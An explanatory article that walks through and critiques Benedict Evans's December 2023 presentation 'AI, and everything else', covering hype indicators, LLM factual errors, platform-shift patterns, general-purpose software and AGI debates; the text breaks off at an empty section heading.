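# Benedict Evans's presentation "AI, and everything else" (December 2023)

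## Benedict Evans, his yearly presentation and the AI boom of 2023

*AI, and everything else* is a slide presentation that the technology analyst Benedict Evans published in December 2023, a year after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. It deals mainly with generative AI, systems that produce text, images or code after training on very large amounts of data. Evans asks whether generative AI is the next "platform shift", like the PC, the web and the smartphone, or something bigger. He offers few answers. Most of the slides hold a question, a chart or a quotation, and together they form a well-informed observer's list of what was still unknown at the end of 2023.

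A platform shift, as Evans uses the term, is the technology industry's move to a new kind of computing every 10 to 15 years. In a later presentation, *AI eats the world* (2025), he adds that innovation, investment and company creation all move to the new platform. A large language model (LLM) is a generative AI system that has learned to predict text, and ChatGPT is a chat interface to one. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a much looser term for AI that can do most of the mental work people can do, and there is no agreed test for when it has been reached. Capex (capital expenditure) here mostly means what companies spend on data centres and chips.

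Evans had explained how such systems work in *ChatGPT and the Imagenet moment* (2022), an essay published two weeks after ChatGPT came out. (ImageNet is the collection of labelled photographs on which image recognition first began to work well.) Earlier machine learning recognised patterns, so a system trained on enough pictures of cats could pick out the cat in a new picture. Generative systems, as Evans put it, run this in reverse, using the pattern to make something new that seems to fit it. But something can fit the pattern and still be false. When Evans asked ChatGPT for a biography of himself, the result placed him at a firm he had left and falsely credited him with a job at the consultancy Bain, a company of his own and several books.

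### The analyst and his series

Evans began his career in investment banking as a sell-side equity analyst covering telecoms, writing research on listed companies for a bank's investor clients. According to the Computer History Museum's short biography, *Benedict Evans*, he then worked in strategy and business development at the phone company Orange and the broadcasters Channel 4 and NBC Universal. He later worked for himself as a mobile industry analyst. In 2014 he joined Andreessen Horowitz, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, as a partner and analyst, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with Benedict Evans About AI and Software* (2026). He left in 2020 and has been independent since. On the "About" slide of the December 2023 presentation, he describes his job as mostly "trying to work out what questions to ask", which also describes the earlier slides well.

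By then he had a large audience. His weekly newsletter had 24,000 subscribers in November 2014, when Elmer-DeWitt (2014), in *Mobile is eating the world*, introduced him to readers of Fortune, and the December 2023 slides give 175,000. That second number is only a rough one. The same 175,000 appears on his slides of February 2023, and it still stands in his current biography, *What matters in tech?*

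Evans's yearly presentation goes back to 2013. The first was "Mobile is eating the world", a title that plays on "Software is eating the world", the 2011 slogan of Marc Andreessen, whose firm Evans was about to join. Elmer-DeWitt reported 100,000 downloads of the 2014 version within about two days. Evans kept the title until 2016, and from 2017 to 2023 he gave each edition a new one. *Presentations*, the list on his site, includes "Ten Year Futures" for 2017, "The End of the Beginning" for 2018, two presentations dated 2020, and "Three Steps to the Future" for 2021. The titles reflect the mood of an industry that had grown used to its last great novelty, the smartphone, and had not yet found the next one.

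Most of the previous presentation still reflects that mood. The first part of *The New Gatekeepers* (Evans, 2023), dated February 2023, covers rising interest rates and their effect on technology companies, and the second and longest part covers retail, advertising and television. Generative AI comes after virtual reality and crypto, on slides 79 to 92 of about a hundred, under the heading "Meanwhile…". Evans used those slides for demonstrations and the practical questions they raised, such as where advertisements would go if a search engine answered a query itself, and when Shein, the Chinese online fashion company, could generate a dress design in response to a customer's search. One slide compares the talk of 2022 with that of 2023, and the entry for AI changes from "AI is boring now" to "AI will change everything about everything".

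Ten months later the proportions had reversed, and the title "AI, and everything else" describes the new split literally. Slides 2 to 72 of the December presentation cover generative AI, while online retail, the main subject in February, takes up only part of a closing section.

Evans gave a version of the new slides as a 27-minute keynote at Slush, a startup conference in Helsinki, in December 2023. The file was public by 12 December, when Werdmuller (2023) linked to it in a blog post of the same name. Metacast's *AI and Everything Else* (2023) lists a 36-minute episode about the presentation on Evans's own show, Another Podcast, dated 17 December.

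The presentation has been labelled with both 2023 and 2024. Its cover reads December 2023, and the current list on Evans's page *Presentations* places it under 2023, but its file name begins with 2024 and an older copy of the page offers it as the edition "For 2024". The previous presentation has 2023 on its cover and in its file name but is listed under 2022. Evans seems to have made each one around the turn of the year as a look at the year ahead, and to have later listed it under the year that had just ended.

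"AI, and everything else" has 87 slides, including the title and the thank-you. It opens with a dozen slides on the excitement of 2023. The next part, "A platform shift?", is by far the longest at 34 slides. It compares generative AI with earlier platform changes and discusses who will make money from it. "More than a platform shift?" considers whether one general-purpose program could replace many specialised ones. "A path to AGI?" is the shortest part, at 11 slides. "And everything else" covers the older technologies that were still changing shops, television and the car industry while attention was on AI.

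### Measuring the excitement

Evans opens with a quotation from Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, who wrote in March 2023 that two demonstrations of technology in his lifetime had struck him as revolutionary. On the slide, the quotation ends with "the GUI and ChatGPT". The GUI, or graphical user interface, replaced typed commands with windows and icons. Those last words on the slide are a summary. In *The Age of AI has Begun*, Gates ends the sentence at "revolutionary" and then describes how the programmer Charles Simonyi showed him a graphical interface in 1980. Fortune (2023) had summarized the essay in much the same way. Microsoft is OpenAI's main backer, which Evans does not mention here.

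The first chart plots the share of front-page items on Hacker News, a link-sharing site popular with programmers and startup founders, that were about the iPhone, crypto and AI from 2007 to 2023. Evans's caption says that AI "has taken over the tech industry hype cycle". The data come from Schneider's search tool, *Hacker News trends*, which looks for words in headlines. Hacker News provides exact lists of its front pages only from November 2014. For earlier dates, Schneider estimates them by taking each day's highest-scoring items, 115 on a weekday and 80 at the weekend. The data for the iPhone's early years, the obvious comparison for a new platform, are therefore all estimates. Schneider thinks the approximation is decent, and it probably is for such a coarse comparison. The comparison with crypto relies mostly on exact lists, and Werdmuller found it helpful for showing how different the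 two waves of hype were.

Evans next charts the startups at Y Combinator, an accelerator that gives money and advice to a class of very young companies twice a year. He divides them into AI and other, under the caption "If your startup isn't working on generative AI… what's wrong with you?" In the summer 2023 class, 138 of 229 companies (60%) described themselves as working on AI or machine learning, according to The Daily Upside's *Startup Accelerator Y Combinator Bets Big on AI*. Founders chose that label themselves and had every reason to use it that year. Y Combinator was also looking for AI companies, and Garry Tan, who runs the accelerator, wrote that AI's big presence in the class was "no accident". BusinessWorld, which quotes him, also reports that three quarters of the companies entered the programme without any revenue. The chart is good evidence that founders and their first investors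 wanted to be in AI, but it doesn't show whether customers wanted what these companies were building.

The next slide charts American venture investment in software as a whole, which had fallen from its pandemic peak. Evans writes in the caption that venture is slowing "except in AI", but the chart has no separate line for AI. Figures from Carta's *It's been a tough year to raise VC* do support him, at least for early 2023. Carta makes software that many startups use to keep track of their shares, so it has data on their funding rounds. Among its customers, AI companies raised $754 million in Series A rounds (usually a startup's first large round of venture money) in the first quarter of 2023, 58% more than in the previous quarter. Other companies raised just under $2.1 billion, down 54%. AI's share of the total therefore rose from 10% to 27%, but much of that increase came from the drop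 in funding for other companies. If they had raised as much as in the previous quarter, AI's share would have reached only about 14%.

Evans turns to hardware after two slides on the rush of companies building models and on whether the world will need a few large models or many of all sizes. Nvidia makes the graphics processors (GPUs) on which most AI companies train and run their models, and in his words it "can't keep up". NVIDIA (2023) reported revenue of $18.1 billion for the three months to 29 October 2023, three times as much as a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $14.5 billion of it, up 279%. Evans's caption puts the company's operating profit at 40% of revenue, which is too low. Nvidia's operating income that quarter was $10.4 billion, or 57% of revenue, up from 10% a year earlier. Over the first nine months of its financial year, the margin was 50%.

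Evans writes that the "big three" cloud platforms, which rent out computing power over the internet, may spend $100 billion on infrastructure in 2023. His chart covers Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business AWS, and Google's parent Alphabet, along with Facebook's owner Meta, which does not rent out computing in the same way. The 2023 figure is an estimate, and the totals include leased equipment and everything these companies build, whether or not it is for AI. Two years later, Evans's figure for the four largest spenders was about $400 billion.

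The Nvidia chart and the capex chart mostly show the same spending. When Microsoft buys GPUs for a data centre, the purchase is capex for Microsoft and revenue for Nvidia. Nvidia named cloud providers, consumer internet companies and language-model startups as the first movers among its customers. This spending was a bet on demand that had yet to appear.

Under the heading "What's our AI strategy?", Evans cites an April 2023 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey as evidence of demand outside the technology industry. McKinsey asked corporate managers in seven sectors, from finance to energy, whether they used generative AI for work, for private purposes or for both, had only tried it, or had never touched it. Evans reads the answers as "huge interest in old economy companies after just a few months". The answers do show interest, but they don't measure what the companies had put to use, because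 the question was about the managers' own habits. Even a manager who had used ChatGPT once, for something unrelated to work, counts as having tried it.

The next slide gives two figures, 100 million weekly active users for ChatGPT and $1.3 billion of revenue for OpenAI. The user figure is solid enough as a company's own count. Brady (2023) reported in *ChatGPT hits 100 million weekly users, introduces tailored AI apps* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced it at the company's developer conference on 6 November 2023.

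The $1.3 billion figure is an annual run rate, not what OpenAI took in during 2023. The Hindu, citing the news site The Information, reported that Altman had told staff in October that revenue was running at $1.3 billion a year. A run rate multiplies a recent month's revenue, here a little over $100 million, by twelve, so for a company growing this fast it is well above the year's actual revenue. By the end of December the run rate was $1.6 billion, which the headline of Fox Business' *OpenAI raked in over $1.6 billion in revenue this year* (2023) also presented as revenue for the year. Willison (2024), a software developer and blogger, quotes figures from internal documents later seen by The New York Times. They put ChatGPT's 2023 revenue at $700 million, excluding OpenAI's sales to other businesses, and imply that the whole company was earning about $17 million a month at the start of that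 year. Steady growth from there to the December rate would give roughly $900 million for the year. That is still far more than the $28 million OpenAI earned in 2022, so Evans's point about excitement holds.

Evans gives regulation one slide, "And a rush to regulate?", then moves from figures to interpretation on slide 13, headed "Yes, but what is this?" He writes that almost everyone in tech agrees that "this is The Thing", but that it is much less clear what that means. He offers three possibilities, all as questions. Generative AI may be the next platform shift, in which case the PC, the web and the smartphone can help predict what comes next. It may change the nature of software, so that one program does work that used to take hundreds. Or it may lead to AGI, for which there is no earlier case to learn from.

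*The New Gatekeepers* had ended its pages on AI with a similar set of three readings. The first was only "a second wave of machine learning", and Evans had added "minority view" in brackets beside AGI. By December he was presenting the first as a candidate for the next platform and had dropped the note beside AGI.

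## The argument that generative AI is the next platform shift

In slides 14 to 47, Evans takes up the first of the three possibilities. Most of these slides hold a picture or a short question, but together they form an argument. The technology industry changes platform every 10 to 15 years, and generative AI has arrived more or less on schedule. Few people can say what it is for, but that is not a strong objection, because new technologies tend to look useless before they look exciting. Earlier shifts followed a pattern in who made money, so that pattern is the place to start.

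### Platforms and S-curves

On slide 15 Evans lists five platforms: mainframes, PCs, the web (with open source), smartphones (with the cloud) and generative AI. He then draws an S-curve, a line that rises slowly, then steeply, and then flattens out, and labels its three stretches "Why is this useful?", "Exciting!" and "Boring". He puts smartphones at the top, describing them as "amazing and boring". Machine learning is well on its way there after ten years, and generative AI starts a new curve at the bottom. The curve has no dates or units, so it describes technologies more than it measures them. Donnelly's *Standing on the shoulders of giants* describes the same curve in an earlier edition of the yearly presentation, when smartphones were already boring and the next technology was still undecided.

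Evans drew up the list after each platform had won, so what he expected to come next before ChatGPT came out is a fairer test of the pattern. *What comes after smartphones?* (Evans, 2020) gave the same sequence from mainframes to smartphones. It suggested that virtual or augmented reality could perhaps replace the phone, and also that there might be nothing after smartphones any time soon. In January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT came out, Evans's *Three Steps to the Future* surveyed what people in tech were dreaming about for 2030. It presented the metaverse as "the next platform after smartphones" and put AI in a list of everything else, between plant-based meat and ESG. The 10-to-15-year interval between platforms suggested that a new one was due but did not help predict what it would be.

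Evans deserves some credit for seeing AI's importance early. In 2016, *Disrupting mobile* suggested that AI could have an effect comparable to the web's, and in the 2020 essay he called it "very obvious" that machine learning was remaking the industry. But he had placed machine learning in a second progression underneath the visible platforms, where it followed databases, client/server systems, open source and cloud. The December 2023 slide merges the two progressions and puts generative AI at the end.

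The 2020 essay also explained why platforms succeed one another. Each new one opened up a much larger market, which attracted investment and new companies. By then more than 4 billion of the world's 5.7 billion adults had a smartphone, so there were too few people left for another platform to grow that way. Generative AI doesn't change this, since people use it on the phones and PCs they already own. If it belongs in the lower row, as a new way of building software, it could change every product and still leave Apple and Google in control of the devices. The slides don't separate the two cases or explain why machine learning gets its own S-curve but no place among the platforms. Evans has kept changing the list, adding the database language SQL beside PCs in November 2024, then dropping the secondary entries and trying a question mark after generative AI in May 2025.

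The S-curve has a similar weakness, because it describes technologies that became widely adopted and leaves out those that looked useless at first and turned out to be of little use. In January 2022 Evans had compared drones, 3D printing and games consoles with the internet and smartphones to warn that impressive technology doesn't always become universal. He had also charted the "winters" in which interest in AI and virtual reality collapsed for years. The December 2023 curve shows none of this.

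### The 2013 analogy and the paper that does not exist

Evans bases his case for patience mainly on the history of machine learning. By 2013 computers had become good at recognising what was in a photograph, and he captions the usual reaction "That's clever, but so what?" Machine learning also solved a number of other problems that nobody had been able to solve, and people came to see them all as pattern recognition. They could then ask what other problems they might turn into pattern recognition, including ones with no pictures in them. Evans calls this finding the right level of abstraction.

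Evans's 2022 essay on ChatGPT and ImageNet explains that some tasks are easy for people to do but hard to describe as rules, and that machine learning works out the rules from examples. Ten years after the ImageNet breakthrough, big companies were using machine learning for many things that looked nothing like the early demonstrations, and most of them no longer looked like AI. His usual example is a phone camera that gets every picture in focus.

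For 2023 he repeats the sequence with a Midjourney image, a song about Tesla and SpaceX, and the same caption, but the crucial step is missing. The 2013 diagram has "This is pattern recognition", while the new one has four suggestions, each with a question mark: pattern creation, synthesis and summary, reasoning, or something else. In the 2022 essay he had seemed fairly content with "pattern generation". By October 2023, in *Unbundling AI*, Evans was also calling an LLM "in some senses a reasoning engine", because ChatGPT could read news sites about a story that was not in its training data and work out an answer. The analogy is therefore a reason to keep looking for the right description, but it doesn't prove that there is one or that it will be as fruitful as the last.

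His argument about errors is stronger. Slide 27, "This paper does not exist", uses an example from the economist David Smerdon. Asked for the most cited economics paper, ChatGPT named "A Theory of Economic History", supposedly published in 1969 by Douglass North and a co-author in *The Journal of Economic History*. The paper is invented, but nearly every part of the answer is a good guess. According to the slide, papers in economic history have the most citations, and North is one of the most cited authors. His most cited joint paper appeared in that journal, and economics papers most commonly have two authors. A language model writes its answer a small piece at a time, choosing each piece to be likely given the question and the words so far, so it can combine likely details into a paper that doesn't exist.

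Smerdon's explanation is perhaps a little too neat. The economist John Hicks published a book called *A Theory of Economic History* in 1969. Since the title and year both match, it seems more likely that the model retained part of a real reference and attached it to the wrong author than that it built the title from scratch. Smerdon was working backwards from the output, so his steps are a plausible reconstruction, not a trace of what the model did. Evans's description a few slides later, that the model was trained on everything "but half-remembers it", fits the Hicks case better.

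False references were common at the time. The economists Buchanan, Hill and Shapoval gave the same prompts to two versions of ChatGPT. They reported on the blog Economist Writing Every Day that over 30% of the citations from GPT-3.5 and over 20% from the more powerful GPT-4 did not exist.

On the next three slides, Evans rewrites the user's request. "Answer this question" becomes a search for the sort of text that seems related to questions like this one, and then "What would an answer to this look like?" He had developed this idea in his July 2023 essay *AI and the automation of work*, where he describes repeating his biography test with GPT-4. It gave him different universities and first jobs, but always of the right kind, and never suggested MIT followed by catering management. The essay also mentions a lawyer who asked ChatGPT for precedents and got things that looked like precedents.

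How much an error matters depends on the request. Evans says nobody minds if a scene from *Alien* in the style of Wes Anderson is 92% accurate and gets the hair wrong, but a 2% error in a contract or a piece of JavaScript may break the whole thing.

Many users didn't realize that generative AI makes factual errors. Slide 31 is based on Deloitte's *Generative AI* (2023), a survey of 4,150 people in the UK aged 16 to 75, conducted in May and June 2023. Among those who had heard of generative AI, 28% agreed that it always produces factually accurate responses, compared with 43% of those who had used it. The first group includes the second, so the gap between users and non-users is wider than these figures suggest. Excluding users, the figure is roughly 13% among people who had heard of generative AI.

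Evans's heading is "A little exposure can be misleading", which suggests that using the tools made people trust them. That may be so, since fluent, well-formatted text is persuasive, but a single survey can't rule out the reverse, that people who already trusted the tools were more willing to use them. Evans's slide also omits that 55% of people who had used generative AI for work thought it always accurate, so it isn't obvious that more exposure would have corrected the mistake. The belief has lasted. In a May 2026 Deloitte survey, 63% of UK adults had used generative AI, and 38% of those who had asked it for health advice thought the information always accurate. This question was narrower than the one in 2023, so the two results don't show a trend.

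### Interns and adding machines

Generative AI's answers may be wrong, so its useful applications are those where someone can easily check them. Evans compares this to having "infinite interns", a phrase he first used for older machine learning. An intern can tell that a customer service caller is angry, but no company has enough interns to listen to a hundred million calls. Generative AI adds interns who can write, but someone still has to check their work.

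Slide 36 lists the uses that had appeared by the end of 2023. The early wins were code assistants, brainstorming and autosuggest. Companies were also using LLMs to answer questions from their own documents, and startups were selling "thin wrappers", which add an interface and some data to OpenAI's models. Evans summarizes these uses as ways to "duct-tape the new tool to the problems you already understand". Two more slides show LinkedIn offering to write members' posts and Amazon generating product photographs for sellers.

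Code is a surprising entry, because a year earlier Evans had used JavaScript as his example of something that a small error can ruin. He explained the success in an early 2024 interview with the marketing magazine Contagious, saying that mistakes in code are obvious and easy to deal with. A faulty program often fails when someone runs it, whereas a false legal precedent looks fine until someone looks it up. Brainstorming works for a different reason, because a list of fifty slogans contains better and worse ones but no wrong ones. The time a person takes to notice an error therefore matters more than how often the model makes one. The comparison to infinite interns partly captures this, but the word "infinite" obscures the limited time a person has to check their work.

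The July essay applies the Jevons paradox to office work. The paradox is named after the 19th-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would lead Britain to burn more coal, because people would find new uses for cheaper steam power. Evans says office work has followed the same pattern for 150 years. Typewriters and carbon paper let one clerk produce more than ten times as much text, and companies hired far more clerks. The number of accountants also rose after Dan Bricklin invented the computer spreadsheet in 1979.

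Evans illustrates this with a still from the 1960 film *The Apartment*, and uses it again on slide 42. Jack Lemmon plays an insurance clerk in a vast room of clerks with adding machines. "Everyone in that shot is a cell in a spreadsheet," Evans writes. People first use a new tool for the work they already do, and later change the work to suit it. When such a company bought its first mainframe, it began by automating the clerks' existing tasks, and only later found new ways to run the business. Naughton (2023), who had often tried to make the same point about spreadsheets in lectures, admired the image.

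This is persuasive as history but weaker as a forecast about jobs. If one clerk can do the work of ten, employers need ten times as much clerical work just to keep the same number of clerks. Demand doesn't always grow that much, and Evans writes only that a company "might" do more. The economy was also growing when accounting jobs rose after 1979, so spreadsheets can't explain the whole increase. Evans also concedes that the argument would fail if a machine made no errors and could do everything people can.

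Evans is more convincing on timing, which he estimates at "years, not weeks". Large companies can take 18 months to decide on a purchase. They also tend to buy products, not technology, so a text generator is of no use to a law firm until it is part of software with security, version control and client confidentiality built in.

### Who makes the money

Whether a thin wrapper can become a real business depends partly on a question Evans had raised on slide 7. There might be a few huge, expensive models that everything else relies on, or many models of different sizes and costs, like databases. The comparison goes back at least to 2019, when Evans pointed out in *The deployment phase of machine learning* that every big company has dozens or hundreds of databases from dozens of suppliers, and nobody asks how many there are in the world. He wasn't sure that LLMs would go the same way, and told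 Contagious that "the whole point is massive scale".

If there are only a few models, their owners could raise prices or copy whatever their customers are building. If there are many, a model is a component, and the profit goes to whoever understands the customer. This is why Evans is relaxed about wrappers in *Unbundling AI*. Snap stores its data on Google's cloud, and no one calls it a thin wrapper. A product that only adds a few buttons to someone else's model probably has little protection from competitors, but a legal software company can rent translation and data storage from Amazon or Google without worrying that they will start selling to law firms. The slide omits another possibility, that a handful of companies could build very expensive models so alike that none of them can charge much. By May 2026 Evans thought models looked like commodities so far.

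Slide 39 gives his general pattern for how companies capture value in a platform shift. Incumbents make the new technology a feature of what they already sell. Startups use it to unbundle the incumbents, taking one function and building a better product around it. Sometimes the market itself changes. He gave Contagious the example of London taxis, where step one was the cab firm Addison Lee putting its bookings on a website and step two was Uber.

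The third part is the most valuable and the hardest to foresee, as Evans knew from experience. When he was a mobile analyst in the mid-2000s, every conference had someone predicting that people would get a coupon by text message as they walked past Starbucks. Others modelled what phone companies would earn by charging for each location lookup, but nobody was thinking about taxis. Slide 43 makes the same point. It shows SQL leading to just-in-time supply chains, a phone with multitouch leading to Uber and TikTok, and "a thing that can predict your next word" leading to three question marks.

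Evans uses Adobe as an example of a company "trying to do both". It had followed the feature strategy by adding Generative Fill, which creates new parts of an image on request, to Photoshop. It had also launched Firefly as a separate app, which Evans classes as unbundling. He adds in brackets "and buying Figma", a company whose design software runs in the browser.

Adobe never completed the purchase. On 18 December 2023, within days of the slides appearing, Adobe and Figma announced that they saw "no clear path" to approval from the European Commission and the UK's competition authority. *Adobe to pay Figma a $1B breakup fee* (Nylen and Ford, 2023) reported that Adobe abandoned the $20 billion deal and paid Figma a $1 billion termination fee. The Commission had sent the companies its formal objections in late November, before Evans published, according to the law firm Willkie (2023). Figma,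 now a listed company, was worth about $8.5 billion in early November 2026. 24/7 Wall St. reported that Figma's value then fell roughly 10% in one day after its quarterly results.

The example is less tidy than it looks on the slide. Adobe announced the deal on 15 September 2022, before ChatGPT existed, so it can hardly have been a response to the boom. Elsewhere, Evans uses "unbundling" to mean a startup taking a function away from an incumbent, which doesn't quite describe an incumbent launching its own separate app. The three-part pattern also leaves out a fourth strategy, buying the company that might unbundle you. Incumbents had used it in earlier shifts, but regulators had by now made it much harder.

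### Gatekeepers and the two answers

New platforms also bring new gatekeepers, companies that control access to customers. Evans's usual example is Apple, whose iPhone privacy rules limited how apps could track people for advertising and hurt small brands that found their buyers that way. He applies the same idea to LLMs and the web. For two decades, publishers and shops have practised search engine optimisation (SEO), adjusting their pages to rank higher on Google because people clicked on the links it listed. An LLM reads the pages and writes one answer, so a site can supply the information without getting a visit. On slide 45 Evans asks, "What's the SEO for ChatGPT?", but does not answer. One obvious way to appear in the answer is to pay, and by February 2026 OpenAI had an advertising project, which Evans discusses in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes.

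Users also lose a sign that the answer is uncertain. As Evans notes in *Unbundling AI*, a search engine's ten links imply that any of them might be right, while a chatbot's three paragraphs look like the answer. He doubts that chat will last as the main way to use these systems, and he uses slide 46, which has a picture from the maker of the BlackBerry, to warn against assuming that it will.

Evans ends this part with a rule on slide 47, "Posit: all AI questions have one of two answers". The answers are "It will work like every other platform shift" and "No-one knows". The rule is a good joke and quite useful, since it puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims to know more. But Evans doesn't explain how to tell which questions get which answer. He comes closest in the caption, where he writes that most questions match a pattern "unless you want to know if the pattern will be broken".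 That is circular, because people who ask usually want to know whether the pattern will hold.

The pattern of past platform shifts is easy to apply to some questions about generative AI. Incumbents will add AI features, as they always do, and no one knows who the next Uber will be. The pattern is harder to apply to the number of models, because past shifts produced a few operating systems but a great many databases. It also can't really be proved wrong, because anything that departs from it can be classed as "No-one knows" afterwards.

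Evans was more careful when he talked to Contagious a few weeks later. He called the sequence of platforms "very schematic" and said that several changes, such as open source, the cloud and machine learning, are always going on at once and "all overlap and play off each other". Old leaders often survive. Microsoft and IBM are still around, and mobile turned out to be great for Facebook, a web-era company.

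In the same interview, Evans said that generative AI was spreading much faster than earlier platforms because for users it "is just a website". Nobody had to buy a new device, and the cloud was already there. According to figures in his July essay, PCs took from 1977 to the early 1990s to reach 100 million in use, while ChatGPT had apparently passed 100 million users in about six months. The comparison favors ChatGPT, since trying a free website is a much smaller commitment than buying a computer, but the difference is real. Evans also said that in the iPhone's early years, people could predict a better screen, 3G and a better camera. There was no such list for LLMs, and he did not know what they would be able to do in two or three years.

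## General-purpose software, AGI and the rest of the economy

On slide 48 Evans asks whether generative AI is "More than a platform shift?" and then repeats the Bill Gates quotation from the start of the presentation. This time he focuses on what Gates saw in the graphical interface, which let people choose from the options in front of them instead of learning commands. Generative AI might let them tell the computer what they want.

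In his October 2023 essay *Unbundling AI*, Evans explains why this could be a bigger change than it sounds. A graphical interface can do only what programmers have made buttons for. A language model could in principle do jobs that nobody has made a button for, so one piece of software "could become any tool". In the slides, he links this to a 30-year-old dream in computing, the "agent" that does whatever its user asks. He adds "(or the mainframe)" without explanation, presumably meaning that one huge model serving everybody would resemble the central computers of the 1960s.

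### Alexa and the blank canvas

The technology industry had tried unsuccessfully to build an agent about a decade earlier, with Amazon's Alexa and other voice assistants. Machine learning had made speech recognition good enough for people to ask them anything, but Evans recalls that they could answer only 10 or 20 or 50 kinds of question, because someone at Amazon, Apple or Google had to build each answer by hand. Alexa could give cricket scores, for example, because Amazon had built a module for them. People ended up using the assistants mostly as speakers, clocks and light switches.

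An LLM can also produce the answers, at least in theory. But Evans thinks voice assistants failed for another reason, which LLMs don't fix. Asking a question and getting an answer may be a poor way to do many kinds of work, he says, even if the machine is an AGI and its answers are right.

One difficulty is knowing what to ask, which Evans calls the "blank canvas problem" (slide 55). ChatGPT had begun to offer suggestions, and he wonders what it means when a "universal interface" needs to show people what they could do with it. Excel has a milder form of the problem because its endless grid can be used for almost anything, so Microsoft opens the program on a page of templates.

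Unlike a template, which users can see, change and track their progress through, ChatGPT in 2023 worked by trial and error. The user typed a prompt and, if the result was wrong, changed the prompt and tried again. Evans compares this to the game Battleship, in which players call out squares and wait to hear what they have hit. Guides told users to start with phrases like "imagine you're an ambitious VP at an ad agency", and people had begun to talk about "prompt engineering". Evans objects that if you need a manual, it isn't natural language any more. Users were memorising odd formulas and saving the ones that worked, much as people had done with typed commands before the graphical interface.

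Software companies had turned those commands into buttons, and Evans expects them to do the same with prompts. "Every Unix function became a company", he writes on slide 57, referring to an operating system that people traditionally use by typing short commands. He makes the same claim about Excel templates. A small business can manage its invoices in Excel with lookup formulas and nested IF statements, or it can buy QuickBooks. A task gets its own product when the controls it needs become specific enough to justify one. Companies also move back to general tools, and a consultant once told Evans that half the work was switching clients from Excel to a database and the other half was switching them back.

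### Hundreds of apps or one

Slide 53 repeats a line from Jim Barksdale, who ran the browser company Netscape, about the two ways to make money: "You can bundle, or you can unbundle". Evans applied it earlier to incumbents and startups. Here he asks whether a few big models will absorb most business software or lead to a huge number of new apps.

Evans illustrates the question with a chart of the average number of SaaS (software as a service) apps per company in 2021 and 2023. Companies rent these apps and use them over the internet. The data come from Productiv, which helps companies keep track of them. In his July 2023 essay, Evans puts the figure for large enterprises at 473. He adds that the typical customer has hundreds of apps, both in Productiv's data and in data that the login company Okta collects by a different method.

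These numbers probably overstate how many apps a typical company has, since a firm with only a dozen has little reason to pay for help tracking them. They also don't measure how heavily people use each app, and 2023 was too early for LLMs to have had much effect on the total. The chart gives a rough idea of how much software there is to replace, but it is equally consistent with bundling and unbundling.

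Evans thinks it misunderstands the problem to expect ChatGPT to replace many of those 473 apps with one prompt box. A law firm partner who wants the first draft of a paper needs different controls from an insurance salesperson who is challenging a claim, and probably a model with different training data. Excel and SQL are general-purpose too, and there are still many kinds of database. LLMs may replace some apps, while startups use them to build dozens of new products that take over functions of Word, Salesforce and SAP. That kind of unbundling is how big companies came to have 400 apps.

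Evans compares the two outcomes on slide 60, headed "A product paradox, perhaps?" In a platform shift, general-purpose AI still needs many single-purpose products, each with its own interface and sales effort. In what he calls a "paradigm shift", far fewer apps automate far more tasks. He leaves the question open on the slide but leans towards many products in both essays.

Some of his reasons are stronger than others. His complaint about prompt engineering applied to the models of 2023, which needed careful prompting, and better models could resolve it. His example of Excel templates depends on software being expensive to build. If a model could make a small tool on request, with the right buttons for one person's task, nobody would need to found a company around it, and neither half of slide 60 would describe the result very well. The blank canvas problem looks harder to solve because it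 depends on what people think to ask for. But people with a good human assistant manage without a menu, partly because the assistant knows their work and suggests things.

Evans's example of the iPad is perhaps the best support for his doubts about chat. People write with pens, so for decades the industry assumed they would want to use pens with computers. Apple eventually made pen computing that Evans considers technically flawless, but most people have no use for it.

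### Two steering wheels

Slide 61 reads only "Unless, of course…" and introduces the part on AGI. A machine that could do anything a person can do might not need 473 apps or the people who use them.

Evans begins with the difficulty of defining AI, quoting the computer scientist Larry Tesler, who called it "whatever hasn't been done yet". Evans told Contagious that people in the 1970s and early 1980s thought of databases as a sort of AI, but nobody filing expenses today thinks of it as asking an AI for their money back. Slide 64 labels calculators, washing machines and databases "just a machine", and people, dogs and octopuses "general intelligence". A calculator is far better than any person at arithmetic but can do nothing else. Nobody has a good theory of what dogs and octopuses have that calculators lack, so Evans calls AGI "a thought experiment as much as a technology".

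He develops this in *Ways to think about AGI*, a May 2024 essay. Some people define AGI as equal to humans in every way, then assume that more computing power would make it far more intelligent and that it could escape any controls. Their conclusion that it would be dangerous is already contained in those assumptions. Evans compares this to the medieval philosopher Anselm's attempt to prove that God exists from the definition of God. General intelligence might instead turn out to be faster than people but no cleverer, or very useful and about as bright as a dog. This is a fair warning against arguing from definitions, but it doesn't address the more practical worry that engineers may fail to give a powerful system the goals they intended.

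Slide 66, headed "Hence the OpenAI mess", refers to the five days in November 2023 in which OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned as chief executive. Evans presents the episode as a clash between "slow down and worry" and "speed up and worry", although the board said it fired Altman because he had not been consistently candid with it.

The next slides show an image of a car that Evans generated with Midjourney. It looks brilliant at first, but he asks where the door is and why there are two steering wheels. Evans told Contagious that the model doesn't know that cars have steering wheels, and has only learned that similar images have a similar shape in roughly the same place. The same pattern matching produced the imaginary economics paper, and Evans asks whether more of it could ever become understanding.

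Slide 69 gives three views of what scaling up models will achieve. Some researchers think understanding will emerge with scale, so that a large enough model would somehow know about steering wheels in the way people do. Others think that with enough scale, the lack of understanding won't matter. A model might make a million pictures of cars and put two steering wheels in only one of them, though it still wouldn't know what was wrong with that one. The third view is that progress will flatten out until someone makes further breakthroughs, and nobody knows what those are, to which Evans adds a shrugging emoji.

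The idea that understanding might not matter is the most interesting of these, because it turns a philosophical question into one about error rates. Its weakness is in handling unusual cases. A few cars for teaching learners have two steering wheels, and anyone who knows what a steering wheel is for can see why, but a model that had learned only that two are rare would have much less basis for working out why. The picture is also slightly odd evidence for a slide about LLMs, since a chatbot of the time could easily have written that a car has one steering wheel.

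Evans then suggests in brackets that maybe people don't have general intelligence either. He described this to Contagious as a drunken graduate-student conversation, but he added that people are prone to cognitive biases and bad at statistics, which suggests that their picture of the world is also just good enough most of the time.

On slide 71 Evans asks whether tests of AI models measure reasoning, information retrieval and pattern matching, or only "the ability to look like people". He also asks whether to test models on things people do badly or things they do well. People who pass a hard exam can usually do a range of related things, so an employer can learn a lot from their results. A model with the same score may have seen similar questions in training, and may still fail at something a child could do, such as counting steering wheels.

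### The distance to the moon

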